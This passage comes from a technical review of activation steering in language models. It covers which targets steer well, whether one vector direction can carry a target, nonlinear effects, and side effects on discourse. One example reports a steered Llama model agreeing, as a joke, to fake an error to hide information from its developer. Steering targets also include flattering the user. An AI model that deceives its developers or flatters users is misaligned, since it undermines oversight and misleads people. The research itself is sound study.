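Targets at the discourse level can differ from each other as much as surface targets differ from abstract ones. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They made each vector from five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that don't, each combined with 20 questions, and added it at layer 15. A judge model then scored the behaviour from 0 to 100, with these averages:

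| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Flattering the user | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | A pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

All four categories concern the whole response, yet steering scored almost 40 points higher on personality traits than on public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model writes but can't supply the knowledge it needs to imitate Marie Curie convincingly. This limit may apply only to this kind of vector. Hernandez and colleagues did get a model to use new facts about a person by editing its representation of that person's name, but they trained the edit for that purpose.

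Among formatting targets, steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak take this as a sign that steering is poor at precise formatting, though they edited only one layer and acknowledge that other behaviours may respond better at other layers.

The high trait scores also don't measure whether replies are relevant and coherent, which a successful edit requires. Across all behaviours, steered replies averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. A reply could therefore score highly for neuroticism while ignoring the question, which Fan and colleagues would count as oversteering.

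Even the ranking of categories isn't stable. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, stock characters and formatting cues peaked highest, at modest strengths. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the main results, and Bas and Novak don't reconcile the two. Only the poor performance of public figures appears in both.

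Bas and Novak also looked for a way to predict which behaviours would steer well. The distance between the average hidden states with and without the behaviour was no help, with a correlation of −0.05 with the steering score. By contrast, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, build on a separation measure that does predict how steerable a target is, and they report that it also reliably identifies the best layer. The measure, called the discriminability index, is conventionally a distance divided by a spread:

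$$d' = \frac{\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average positions along the steering direction of texts with and without the target, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within each group. A gap of 4 between the averages with a spread of 4 gives $d'$ = 1. A gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives $d'$ = 4, so it separates the texts much better despite being smaller. This may be why the two findings differ, though the studies also used different targets.

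### Surface targets that steer well

Steering controls some surface targets very well. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model on which Xu and colleagues' string targets failed. The prompts didn't mention the required format, and without steering the model never wrote entirely in lowercase or entirely in capitals. Steering with differences of means produced valid JSON, a format for structured data, in 97.6 percent of outputs, lowercase in 95.6 percent and capitals in 65.5 percent. Asking for lowercase in the prompt worked only 80 percent of the time.

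These figures come from automatic checks of the format, which don't test whether the text answers the prompt. All the JSON outputs also began with the odd string "fastjson", so some of them might fail a stricter test. Even so, the results are evidence against a general rule that surface targets are hard to steer.

Stolfo and colleagues had less success with a wider set of formats, including quotation marks around the whole reply, bullet lists and 19 output languages. They calculated the steering strength from a formula instead of tuning it for each format. When the prompt didn't mention the format, steering raised the average success rate across four models from about 10 to about 30 percent. When the prompt stated the format, the models complied 60 to 90 percent of the time without steering, and steering clearly helped two of the four.

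Xie and Stolfo et al. took their vectors from the last token of a prompt with instructions to use the format, while Fan et al. and Xu et al. used finished texts that show the target. This difference could matter a great deal when the target is a single word. If an answer contains "hooray" once, most of its hidden states have little to do with that word, whereas a prompt requiring "hooray" puts the model in a state where it is about to comply. Ye et al.'s comparison of the two sources supports this explanation.

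The layer could matter too. Xie edited layer 31 of Gemma, while Xu and colleagues edited layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues also used late layers for single words. But Xie's targets differed from Xu and colleagues', so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the layer.

As with a formal tone, the text already written makes JSON and lowercase more likely to continue. Once a reply opens with a brace and a quoted label, JSON is the likely continuation even without steering. Nothing in the preceding text makes "Hooray" likely, and to produce an exact number of bullet points, the model has to end the list even though the earlier bullets make another one likely.

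### Why tense and word senses can succeed

Klerings and colleagues' high success rates for tense also count against the idea that abstract targets are simply easier. Tuning explains part of the difference between their results and those of Fan and colleagues. The tense figures are the best from a search over layers and strengths, whereas the 12 percent for surface targets on Gemma probably averages over good and bad strengths. The amount of data can also change which strengths work. Bas and Novak found that a vector for a vegan persona worked at higher strengths when they made it from more examples.

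However, Xu and colleagues tuned the strength for every target, so tuning can't explain why their strings failed. A more important difference is that nearly every English sentence needs a verb with a tense. An edit towards the past therefore only has to shift a choice the model must make anyway, while an edit towards "self-authored" has to force in a word that few sentences have a place for.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with word senses show this difference within the lexical level. The same vectors, aimed at the same words, worked much better in sentences that suggested a related word than in unrelated sentences, so the level of the target can't explain the difference.

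Xu and colleagues made forcing especially hard by choosing rare strings. In their instructions for generating these targets, they asked for features unlikely to appear unprompted. One example expresses positive sentiment with "vernalization", a botanical term for flowering brought on by cold.

Making a rare word appear reliably takes a much larger edit than making a common type of word appear. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes "hooray" once in a million tokens, and that all enthusiastic words together make up one token in 200. An edit that makes each of them ten times as likely raises the number of enthusiastic words in a 200-token reply from 1 to about 10, but "hooray" still appears in only about one reply in 500. To appear in half of the replies, "hooray" would have to become about 3,500 times as likely, which means raising its score by about 8 points instead of 2.3. If the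 same vector also promotes the other enthusiastic words, they will probably fill the reply before "hooray" becomes common.

The calculation also shows that a broad target is easier to hit. Exclamation marks, praise and cheerful verbs can all make a reply enthusiastic, while only one word satisfies a demand for "hooray". A lenient judge could add to this advantage, but it exists even with a strict one. When Xu and colleagues compared their judge with people, agreement was 0.83 for intents, 0.84 for manners and 0.92 for strings, where 1 is perfect, so the scores for abstract targets are somewhat less certain.

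Harsh grading of string targets doesn't explain the collapse either. Prompts scored around 3 out of 4 on these targets under the same judge instructions, so the judge did give high marks when the string appeared. The instructions do seem harsh on strings, since a passing mention earns only 2 points.

### The missing comparison with grammar

Neither large comparison shows where syntax belongs in the ranking. SteerEval has no grammar domain. Fan and colleagues list only one plainly grammatical target, using the passive at least once, and they report no separate result for it. Their list also includes commands and "if … then" reasoning, but these depend on what the sentence does as well as on its form.

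The *LinguaLens* experiments come closest to including it, but Zhang describes them as tests of individual autoencoder features on specially built sentences, so their scores aren't comparable with success rates for whole responses.

A fairer comparison of linguistic levels would use targets that are about equally common without steering, such as the word "however", a verb in the perfect and an explicit warning, each present in perhaps one reply in twenty. Researchers could make all the vectors the same way, search the same layers, and report both the success rate at the best strength and the number of strengths that work. Any remaining difference would be much better evidence about linguistic level than the current averages. Adding a syntactic group to an existing benchmark wouldn't be enough, because grammatical targets also vary in difficulty, as the contrast between tense and the passive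 suggests.

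## Whether one direction can carry a target

Some targets may be hard to steer because no single vector suits them. A difference of means averages over many examples, and researchers add the resulting vector to hidden states whatever the prompt. This works only if roughly the same change produces the target in every context. The change needed to produce a passive sentence, a warning or a joke may differ from one context to another.

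The usual argument for steering has four premises:

- The target corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states.
- Examples with and without the target reveal that direction.
- Adding more of the vector strengthens the target in proportion.
- The same vector works across contexts.

The claims about direction and proportion come from the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt quotes a version by Chris Olah of Anthropic that has two parts. Under "composition as addition", a model represents informal feedback by adding a vector for informality to one for feedback. Under "intensity as scaling", a stronger or more certain feature gets a longer vector.

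Even if both parts are true, a researcher's examples may not reveal the direction. Steering can also work if both are false, because the direction only has to be roughly right over the range of strengths people use. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a small edit that works on familiar prompts is weak evidence that the direction has the same meaning everywhere, and unfamiliar prompts are a harder test.

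### Edits that push the wrong way

Tan and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's persona and attitudes. For each question, they took the score of the answer that shows the target behaviour and subtracted the score of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A steerability of 2 means that each unit of strength raises the difference by 2 points, and a negative steerability means that the edit shifts the model toward the other answer.

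In several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the same Llama model on 36 such datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, from 3 percent in some datasets to 50 percent in others, although the average effect was as intended. They counted shifts of any size, so some of these reversals were probably too small to change the model's answer.

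One cause of the variation between questions is the letter that labels the answer. Tan and colleagues balanced their examples so that the target behaviour was equally often under "A" and "B". This keeps a constant preference for one letter out of the vector, but the vector's effect can still depend on the letter. Llama was easier to steer towards accepting correction when that answer was "B", and towards claiming self-awareness when that answer was "A". Such biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

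They also tested the vectors on prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Targets that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unedited model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

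The same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A poor result therefore seems to depend more on the target, or on how the questions were written, than on the model.

### Whether examples reveal the direction

Sampling noise from using too few examples can't be the main cause of these failures. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but with 200 or more, a fresh sample gave almost the same vector each time, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Their main experiments used 250 examples.

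Prompt format changed the vectors' direction much more. The seven formats used the same questions but differed in whether the prompt included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. The vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average.

Quite different vectors can have the same effect. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, but adding either one right before the output raises the score of a word with output vector (1, 0, 0) by 1. Their other entries may have side effects that a multiple-choice score doesn't measure. So a direction found from examples can be useful without being *the* direction of the target, if there is one.

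Steering is more likely to succeed when the examples are consistent. Braun and colleagues compared each example's difference vector with the average. When the vectors pointed the same way as the average, steering had larger effects and less often had the opposite of the intended effect. It also worked better when texts with and without the target were well separated along the steering direction.

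Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 multiple-choice datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference of means, and each trace is the sum of the variances of the hidden-state entries in one group. If $\mu$ has length 4 and each group has a total variance of 4, the ratio is 16/8 = 2. The ratio includes spread in every direction, while the discriminability index includes only spread along the steering vector.

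The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model. Across models, it was 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets, and the same after controlling for layers. Part of this correlation may arise because, if the steering vector keeps its natural length, a longer $\mu$ both raises the ratio and makes each unit of strength a bigger push. But the average cosine between the individual differences and $\mu$ doesn't depend on the length of $\mu$, and it predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. The consistency of the differences therefore seems to matter apart from the length of $\mu$.

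To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial hidden states by mixing a known target direction with random other features. They computed a difference of means and checked how closely it matched the known direction. The closeness of the match correlated strongly with the signal-to-noise ratio (rank correlation 0.91), weakly with the number of other features in the mix (−0.33), and not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped.

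The likely explanation is that well-separated examples give a better estimate of the direction. But the artificial data contained a true direction by design, so the experiment can't show that real targets have one. The tests on real models also measured only the scores of the answer options. A vector that reliably shifts those scores might still make the model's free-form writing worse.

### How the direction turns from one question to the next

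Inconsistent examples may come from badly written instructions or from the target itself. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson and colleagues separate the two. ("Rank-1" here means steering with a single vector.) They start from their 500 difference vectors per target, which come from five instruction pairs on each question. They rescale each vector to length one, giving $\hat v_i$, and define alignment as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors:

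$$A = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j$$

$N$ is the number of vectors. Alignment is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Robertson and colleagues compute it at the last token of the prompt, but steer with vectors averaged over the answers.

They also compute $\gamma$, the same average restricted to pairs of vectors from the same question. Their measure of directional heterogeneity, which they call concept granularity, is the ratio

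$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

averaged over layers. A high value means that different instructions agree on the direction for any one question but that the direction changes between questions.

Here are two invented targets with two questions, two instruction pairs and hidden states of two numbers:

| | Question 1, pair A | Question 1, pair B | Question 2, pair A | Question 2, pair B | A | γ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
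| Humour | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Formality | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Both rows contain the same four vectors, so their alignment is equal. For humour, the two vectors within each question have a cosine of 0.8, but the direction changes from one question to the next. For formality, the vectors disagree mostly between instruction pairs. Better instructions might fix the problem for formality but not for humour.

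Robertson and colleagues tested 20 targets, from inventing facts to constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, in models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. More heterogeneous targets took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and had a lower best score (−0.46). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and elsewhere the paper gives a rank correlation of 0.37 for tuning time. Heterogeneity is therefore a useful warning that a target may be hard to steer, but it predicts the difficulty of any single target poorly.

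A target can have low heterogeneity and still score badly. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, apathy had a heterogeneity of only 0.82, but its best score was the lowest of all 20 targets. The score is the average of two ratings out of 100, one for the target and one for coherence. When the model was instructed to write apathetic replies, without steering, the judge still gave them only 46 for coherence. Apathetic replies therefore score badly with or without steering, so a low best score isn't always caused by the direction.

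Still, the direction varies with context. Robertson and colleagues estimate that 42 percent of the variation comes from the question, 16 percent from the instructions, and the rest from how the two combine. Giving more weight to the more consistent instructions improved the score by only 0.1 points. Steering along the main axis on which the questions differed made it 18.8 points worse.

Context can also mean the kind of task. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made vectors in nine ways and applied the same edits while four open-weight models filled in questionnaires about risk or performed risky tasks. Largely separate directions affected the models' self-reported risk-taking and their behavior on the tasks, so risk-taking may be two targets for steering.

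### A missing vector or a missed setting

Steering may fail because the target has no single direction. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) suggests that models often represent behaviours non-linearly, and that adding a fixed vector is too simple to approximate these representations.

Robertson and colleagues think that a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of work to find. Many studies fix one layer for all targets, and some fix the strength too. Braun and colleagues, for example, always edited layer 13, mostly at a strength of 1. When a vector fails in such a study, the vector may be bad, or it may just have needed another layer or strength.

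Robertson and colleagues ran 50 trials per target to measure how many it takes to find a good layer and strength. In each trial, an optimiser picked a layer and strength based on earlier results, and a judge scored 100 steered replies. Reaching 95 percent of the best score in a run took 13.7 trials on average. When they restricted the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, it took 8.2 trials, a reduction of 39.8 percent, and the final score changed by only 0.16 points on average.

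The shortcut noticeably hurt the result in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and target, by 10.8 points in the worst case. For the Golden Gate Bridge in the smallest model, alignment peaked in early layers, but the best edits were at layers 24 and 25. In such cases, alignment at the prompt and alignment over the answers were highest at different layers. Including the best layers by both measures reduced the failures from 8 to 4.

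The claim that a useful vector usually exists is well supported for Gemma 3, where the best scores ranged from 74 to 93, but less so for the other two models. A perfectly coherent reply with no trace of the target would score 50 on this scale. The best edits towards evil scored only 55 in the smallest model and 60 in the largest, so the replies were either barely evil or badly damaged.

It's also unclear how much worse steering gets when every target uses the same layer. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one was about the same for many datasets. Robertson and colleagues stress how much the best layer varies, but in Gemma 3 it was between 28 and 34 for 16 of their 20 targets. The best strengths varied more, from 1.5 to 4.75. In that model, at least, using one strength for every target probably does more harm than using one layer.

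Some failures come from the settings, and others from how the vector is made. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, a difference of means almost never produced the required string, while a trained vector at the same layer often did. This is also a reason to doubt Robertson and colleagues' claim that no single vector can overcome the effect of the question. They tried only three special constructions, none trained by gradient descent, on eight targets.

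### Whether the effect is proportional to the strength

The probability of a target can't be strictly proportional to the steering strength, because it can't exceed 100 percent. At most, scores can change in proportion to the strength. In the worked example of "The dog", each unit of strength raises the score of "barked" by 3 points relative to "barks". If these were the only two possible words, the probability of "barked" would rise from 27 to 88 percent with the first unit and to 99 percent with the second.

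Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, the total probability of all the words for a concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, even though the probabilities of most of the individual words peak and then decline. Real models mostly behaved the same way when a judge checked their replies for the concept. The exceptions included cases where strong steering made punctuation the most likely next token.

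Different prompts start at different points on the curve, so a strength that has no visible effect on one prompt can be more than enough for another, even if the direction is right for both. Some apparent failures to transfer may come from using the wrong strength for the prompt.

*A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that steering needs separate settings for the hidden state's angle and length. Adding a vector changes both at once. In the post's worked example, the hidden state for "The dog" starts at 78 degrees to the past-tense vector. The first unit of strength turns it by 39 degrees and the second by only 15, while its length grows from 2.2 to 5.4 over the two units. Some methods instead rotate the hidden state and keep its length fixed.

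A further option is to keep the direction fixed but let the strength depend on the context. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recently improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model by editing its weights so that it got stuck in repetitive loops less often. According to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, the edit amounts to a form of steering. In simplified notation it is

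$$h' = h + (s \cdot h)\, v$$

where $v$ is the fixed direction and $s \cdot h$ replaces the usual constant strength. They got better results by training $s$, which they call a sensing vector. An edit like this can push hard in one context and hardly at all in another. It can't help if the context calls for a different direction.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's counterexamples depart further from linearity than an S-shaped curve does. In one, a single vector steers for four different tasks at four strengths, so increasing a vector's strength doesn't always give more of the same effect. One of the tasks is to write replies that a judge model would rate as negative in sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task, so adding vectors doesn't always combine their effects.

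It isn't mysterious that a network can do this. Suppose that a later layer has three neurons, each of which outputs zero until the strength $\alpha$ passes its threshold, and that the layer combines them as

$$\max(0, \alpha-1) - 2\max(0, \alpha-2) + \max(0, \alpha-3)$$

The result is 0 at a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards. Another set of neurons with higher thresholds could trigger a second task. A neuron that adds two inputs and has a threshold of 1.5 stays off when one input is 1 and the other is 0, but switches on when both are 1. These neurons are only an illustration, and the real models may use a different mechanism.

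One objection is that such vectors are artificial, since nobody would get one by averaging the hidden states of sarcastic replies. Hewitt answers that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better. Defending the objection would require defining "natural" and showing that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

Hewitt's search shows that directions don't always have fixed meanings. Because the search was deliberate, it can't show how often an ordinary difference of means will produce a series of unrelated tasks as the edit gets stronger. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, stronger edits typically led to incoherent text instead.

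Hewitt uses a distinction from a 2024 essay by Smith between a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, and a weak one, that some are. The counterexamples are consistent with the weak hypothesis, and Hewitt accepts that adding vectors and training linear probes both work well in practice. But the counterexamples show that an edit's effect cannot be predicted from the geometry alone, so even the sum of the nearly perpendicular directions for tense and aspect needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

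### Which targets should have a stable direction

Robertson and colleagues observe that specific targets tend to have higher heterogeneity than abstract ones. These are some of their values:

| Target | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Professional tone | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Moralising | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Mentioning encryption | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
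| Humour | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Adding numbers and dates | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.21 |

Encryption and humour don't fit the pattern. Encryption is a specific topic with a fairly stable direction, while humour is a general trait whose direction changes more. How abstract a target is may matter less than how much it depends on the rest of the text. A professional tone requires similar choices in a recipe and a tax guide, whereas a joke about eggs has little in common with one about tax. Mentioning a bridge in both texts would also require a different connection to each subject.

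At the lexical level, this suggests that forcing a model to output a word will work differently from getting it to use the word where it fits. A single direction added just before the output can raise the score of "bank" in every context. Steering the text towards a bank at an earlier layer may require more than one direction, since the AutoLexSteer vectors differed with the word they replaced.

Tense should have a relatively stable direction, because almost every clause needs a tense and the options are much the same for any verb. The tense features that several languages share also suggest this. Grammatical number may be less stable, since Pythia has one plural feature mainly for people and another mainly for objects. Steering toward the passive probably requires one change before the first noun and a different one at the verb. Robertson and colleagues' measure uses only the last token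 of the prompt, so it could miss this difference completely.

Among discourse targets, formality and hedging should be relatively stable. Warnings are likely to be mixed, because they all share an element of alarm but each concerns a particular danger. Relations between sentences should vary most. For example, a sentence that contrasts with "The nurse opens the window" is unrelated to one that contrasts with "The shop cut its prices". Averaging over many contrasts would cancel most of what is particular to each and might leave little except "but" and "however".

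These are predictions, because Robertson and colleagues' 20 targets include no grammatical forms or relations between sentences. Measuring the heterogeneity of tense, the passive, warnings and contrasts would take little compute, because it needs only hidden states from contrasting prompts, not steered text. Ideally, the measurements would cover several token positions.

Where the direction does change with the context, an edit could choose between several vectors or compute a new one each time. REMEDI already computes new vectors for facts about a person. A compromise that takes less computation is to average over several contexts, as AutoLexSteer did with source words.

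## What else changes when an edit succeeds

An edit can have its intended effect and also change the text in unintended ways. When Klerings and colleagues steered a model towards the present tense, its sentences also changed topic. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to skip paragraphs expressing doubt about its working. On school maths problems, the model wrote 46 percent fewer tokens and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On competition problems, it switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its outputs. Counting English doubt words such as "Wait" would overstate the edit's success, because the count would miss any doubts written in Chinese.

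### Why an edit reaches other levels

An edit can change properties it wasn't meant to, partly because the vectors for different properties overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) compares vectors for several tones of voice at one layer and reports a cosine similarity of 0.46 between casual and empathetic, and −0.45 between concise and expert. Adding the "concise" vector therefore also moves the hidden state away from "expert". In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and its measured warmth fell from 61.5 to 26.5 percent. Steering towards warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged at about 85 percent, perhaps because it was already high.

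The texts used to make a vector can also differ in more than the target. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares vectors for ten concepts, made from either a balanced set of examples or a skewed set with about 90 percent of its examples in one group of topics. With the skewed set, the steering score of a standard averaging method fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its vectors pointed mostly along the topic direction (cosine 0.85). Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

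Because of a similar mismatch, an edit meant to change formality can change vocabulary instead. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes an edit towards formality in a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The model kept repeating "president of the Senate" because the edit had picked up the subject matter of the formal texts. The researchers then took both formal and informal examples from film reviews, so that the two sets shared a subject.

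Computing a vector differently doesn't necessarily help if the examples behind it are at fault. Yuan and Vlachos built a vector to improve reasoning, but it turned out to promote the word "contradiction". When they used the main axis of variation instead of a difference of means, accuracy on valid inferences collapsed in the same way, to 44 percent.

Even a vector that directly changed only its target would have side effects, because each word the model generates affects the words that follow. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports an extreme case, a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning and added only at the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and a fully trained one, although its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word. Supplying that word without the vector reproduced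 a substantial part of the gain. The effect was weaker in a Llama model.

Editing every token adds to these side effects. According to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), each edit spreads through later layers and into later tokens, where the next edit is added to it. The paper instead changes the stored attention vectors once, after the model has read the prompt.

### How common side effects are

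In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour affects others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking the initiative and admitting uncertainty, and could steer about 50 of them in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line relating each behaviour's score to steering strength.

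Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which edits tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and many other scores changed too.

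Overlap between vectors predicted these side effects poorly, with the best measure of similarity explaining at most 23 percent of the variation. Side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered, and a similarity score can't capture this because it is the same in both directions. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like these.

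Ong and colleagues could predict the direction of a side effect better by estimating how the edit changes on its way through the network:

$$\text{predicted effect of } i \text{ on } j = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for the steered behaviour, $W$ is a matrix that predicts later hidden states from earlier ones, and $r_j$ is a probe for the other behaviour. Swapping the two behaviours changes the prediction because the steered behaviour is represented by a vector and the other by a probe. Among the largest predicted effects, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The method needs no steered text, so it could help decide which properties to check. The scores themselves are less reliable, because although two judge models agreed closely, blind human ratings reproduced the judge's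 ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

### How steering changes discourse

Adarsh and colleagues studied discourse. They steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 11 behaviours, including seeking wealth, being conscientious and condoning physical force. They used 8,284 questions about these behaviours, each with two opposing answers. The models replied to each question without steering and at each of eight steering strengths, four towards the behaviour and four away from it.

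To find out what else had changed, the researchers had a judge model compare 288 pairs of steered and unsteered replies and list the differences. One person reduced its 1,028 suggestions to 26 dimensions. A human annotator then scored 120 pairs, and the researchers kept a dimension only if these scores agreed well enough with the majority of three judge runs on which reply had more of it. Fifteen dimensions met this standard, though agreement on most of them was only moderate. Hedging, persuasion and the use of examples were dropped, so the results don't cover them.

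Three models, 11 behaviours and 15 dimensions give 495 tests, of which 424 (86 percent) showed a significant change. That count is a poor measure of how large the changes were. Most behaviours had about 1,000 questions, each answered at eight strengths, so even a small average shift would be significant.

Steering significantly increased ambiguity in 94 percent of the tests, contradiction in 91 percent and metaphor in 76 percent, although all three remained uncommon. Repetition rose in 61 percent. Formality fell in 46 percent of tests and rose in 30 percent, and support from evidence fell in 49 percent and rose in 33 percent. Reasoning tended to become deeper in Qwen and shallower in the other two models.

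An edit meant to change only a model's decision can also change its register. In one example, Llama is asked whether it would fake an error to hide information from a developer. Without steering, it declines in formal prose, but with steering it jokes "just kidding, I am perfect" and agrees to do it.

Some of the changes may follow from whether the model agrees or disagrees. When Qwen rejected a statement that AI would bring only benefits, it listed risks such as job losses. When steering made it accept the statement, it just agreed. The judge counts this as a loss of reasoning, but people also tend to give more reasons when they disagree.

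Researchers often use perplexity to check for damage, but it would not reveal most of these changes, because a casual reply can be just as predictable as a formal one. Its correlation with the 15 dimensions was never higher than 0.38.

The behaviour vectors had almost no overlap with the discourse vectors at the middle layers, where most of the edits took place, but the overlap grew towards the later layers. Two vectors that are perpendicular at the edited layer can therefore still affect the same property of the text.

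### Repairing a discourse change

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo the changes by adding another vector. For formality, this was a difference of means between unsteered replies that the judge had scored 2 (strongly formal) and 0 (not formal). If $v_b$ is the behaviour vector and $v_d$ the vector for the discourse dimension, the combined edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha v_b + s\,k|\alpha|\,v_d$$

The sign $s$ is 1 if steering removed the dimension and −1 if steering introduced it. The number $k$ sets the size of the repair relative to the original edit. They tested three versions:

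- adding both vectors at the same layer, as in the equation
- adding the discourse vector at the layer where it works best
- adding both at the same layer, after removing the part of the discourse vector that points along the behaviour vector

The last version projects $v_b$ out of $v_d$ by subtracting $v_b$, multiplied by $(v_d\cdot v_b)/(v_b\cdot v_b)$, from $v_d$. Suppose $v_b$ = (2, 1, 0) and $v_d$ = (3, −1, 2). Both dot products are 5, so the fraction is 1 and the projection leaves (1, −2, 2). Suppose also that steering has introduced the dimension, and the repair subtracts its vector at full strength. Without the projection, the total edit is (2, 1, 0) − (3, −1, 2) = (−1, 2, −2). Its dot product with $v_b$ is 0, so the repair has cancelled the push towards the behaviour. With the projection, the total edit is (2, 1, 0) − (1, −2, 2) = (1, 3, −2). Its dot product with $v_b$ is 5, the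 same as for $v_b$ alone, so the repair leaves the push intact.

In the experiments, all three versions performed about equally well, presumably because the vectors hardly overlapped at those layers in the first place.

The researchers tested six dimensions on replies that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other. For each reply they raised $k$ until the judge's score returned to its original value. This happened in 78 percent of the 11,833 cases:

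| Dimension | Restored |
|---|---|
| Evaluative language | 93% |
| Technical terms | 86% |
| Formality | 83% |
| Depth of reasoning | 80% |
| Contextualisation | 79% |
| Repetition | 48% |

Removing something was usually easier than restoring it. Repairs succeeded 96 percent of the time when they removed extra reasoning, but only 63 percent when they restored lost reasoning. The repetition vector probably did worst because too few unsteered replies were repetitive, so the researchers had to build it from steered ones.

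The 78 percent is a favourable estimate. It uses whichever version worked best for each model, dimension and direction. The search also tried up to nine values of $k$ and stopped at the first success, so an inconsistent judge had several chances to return the desired score. In practice, nobody would know in advance which replies needed repair.

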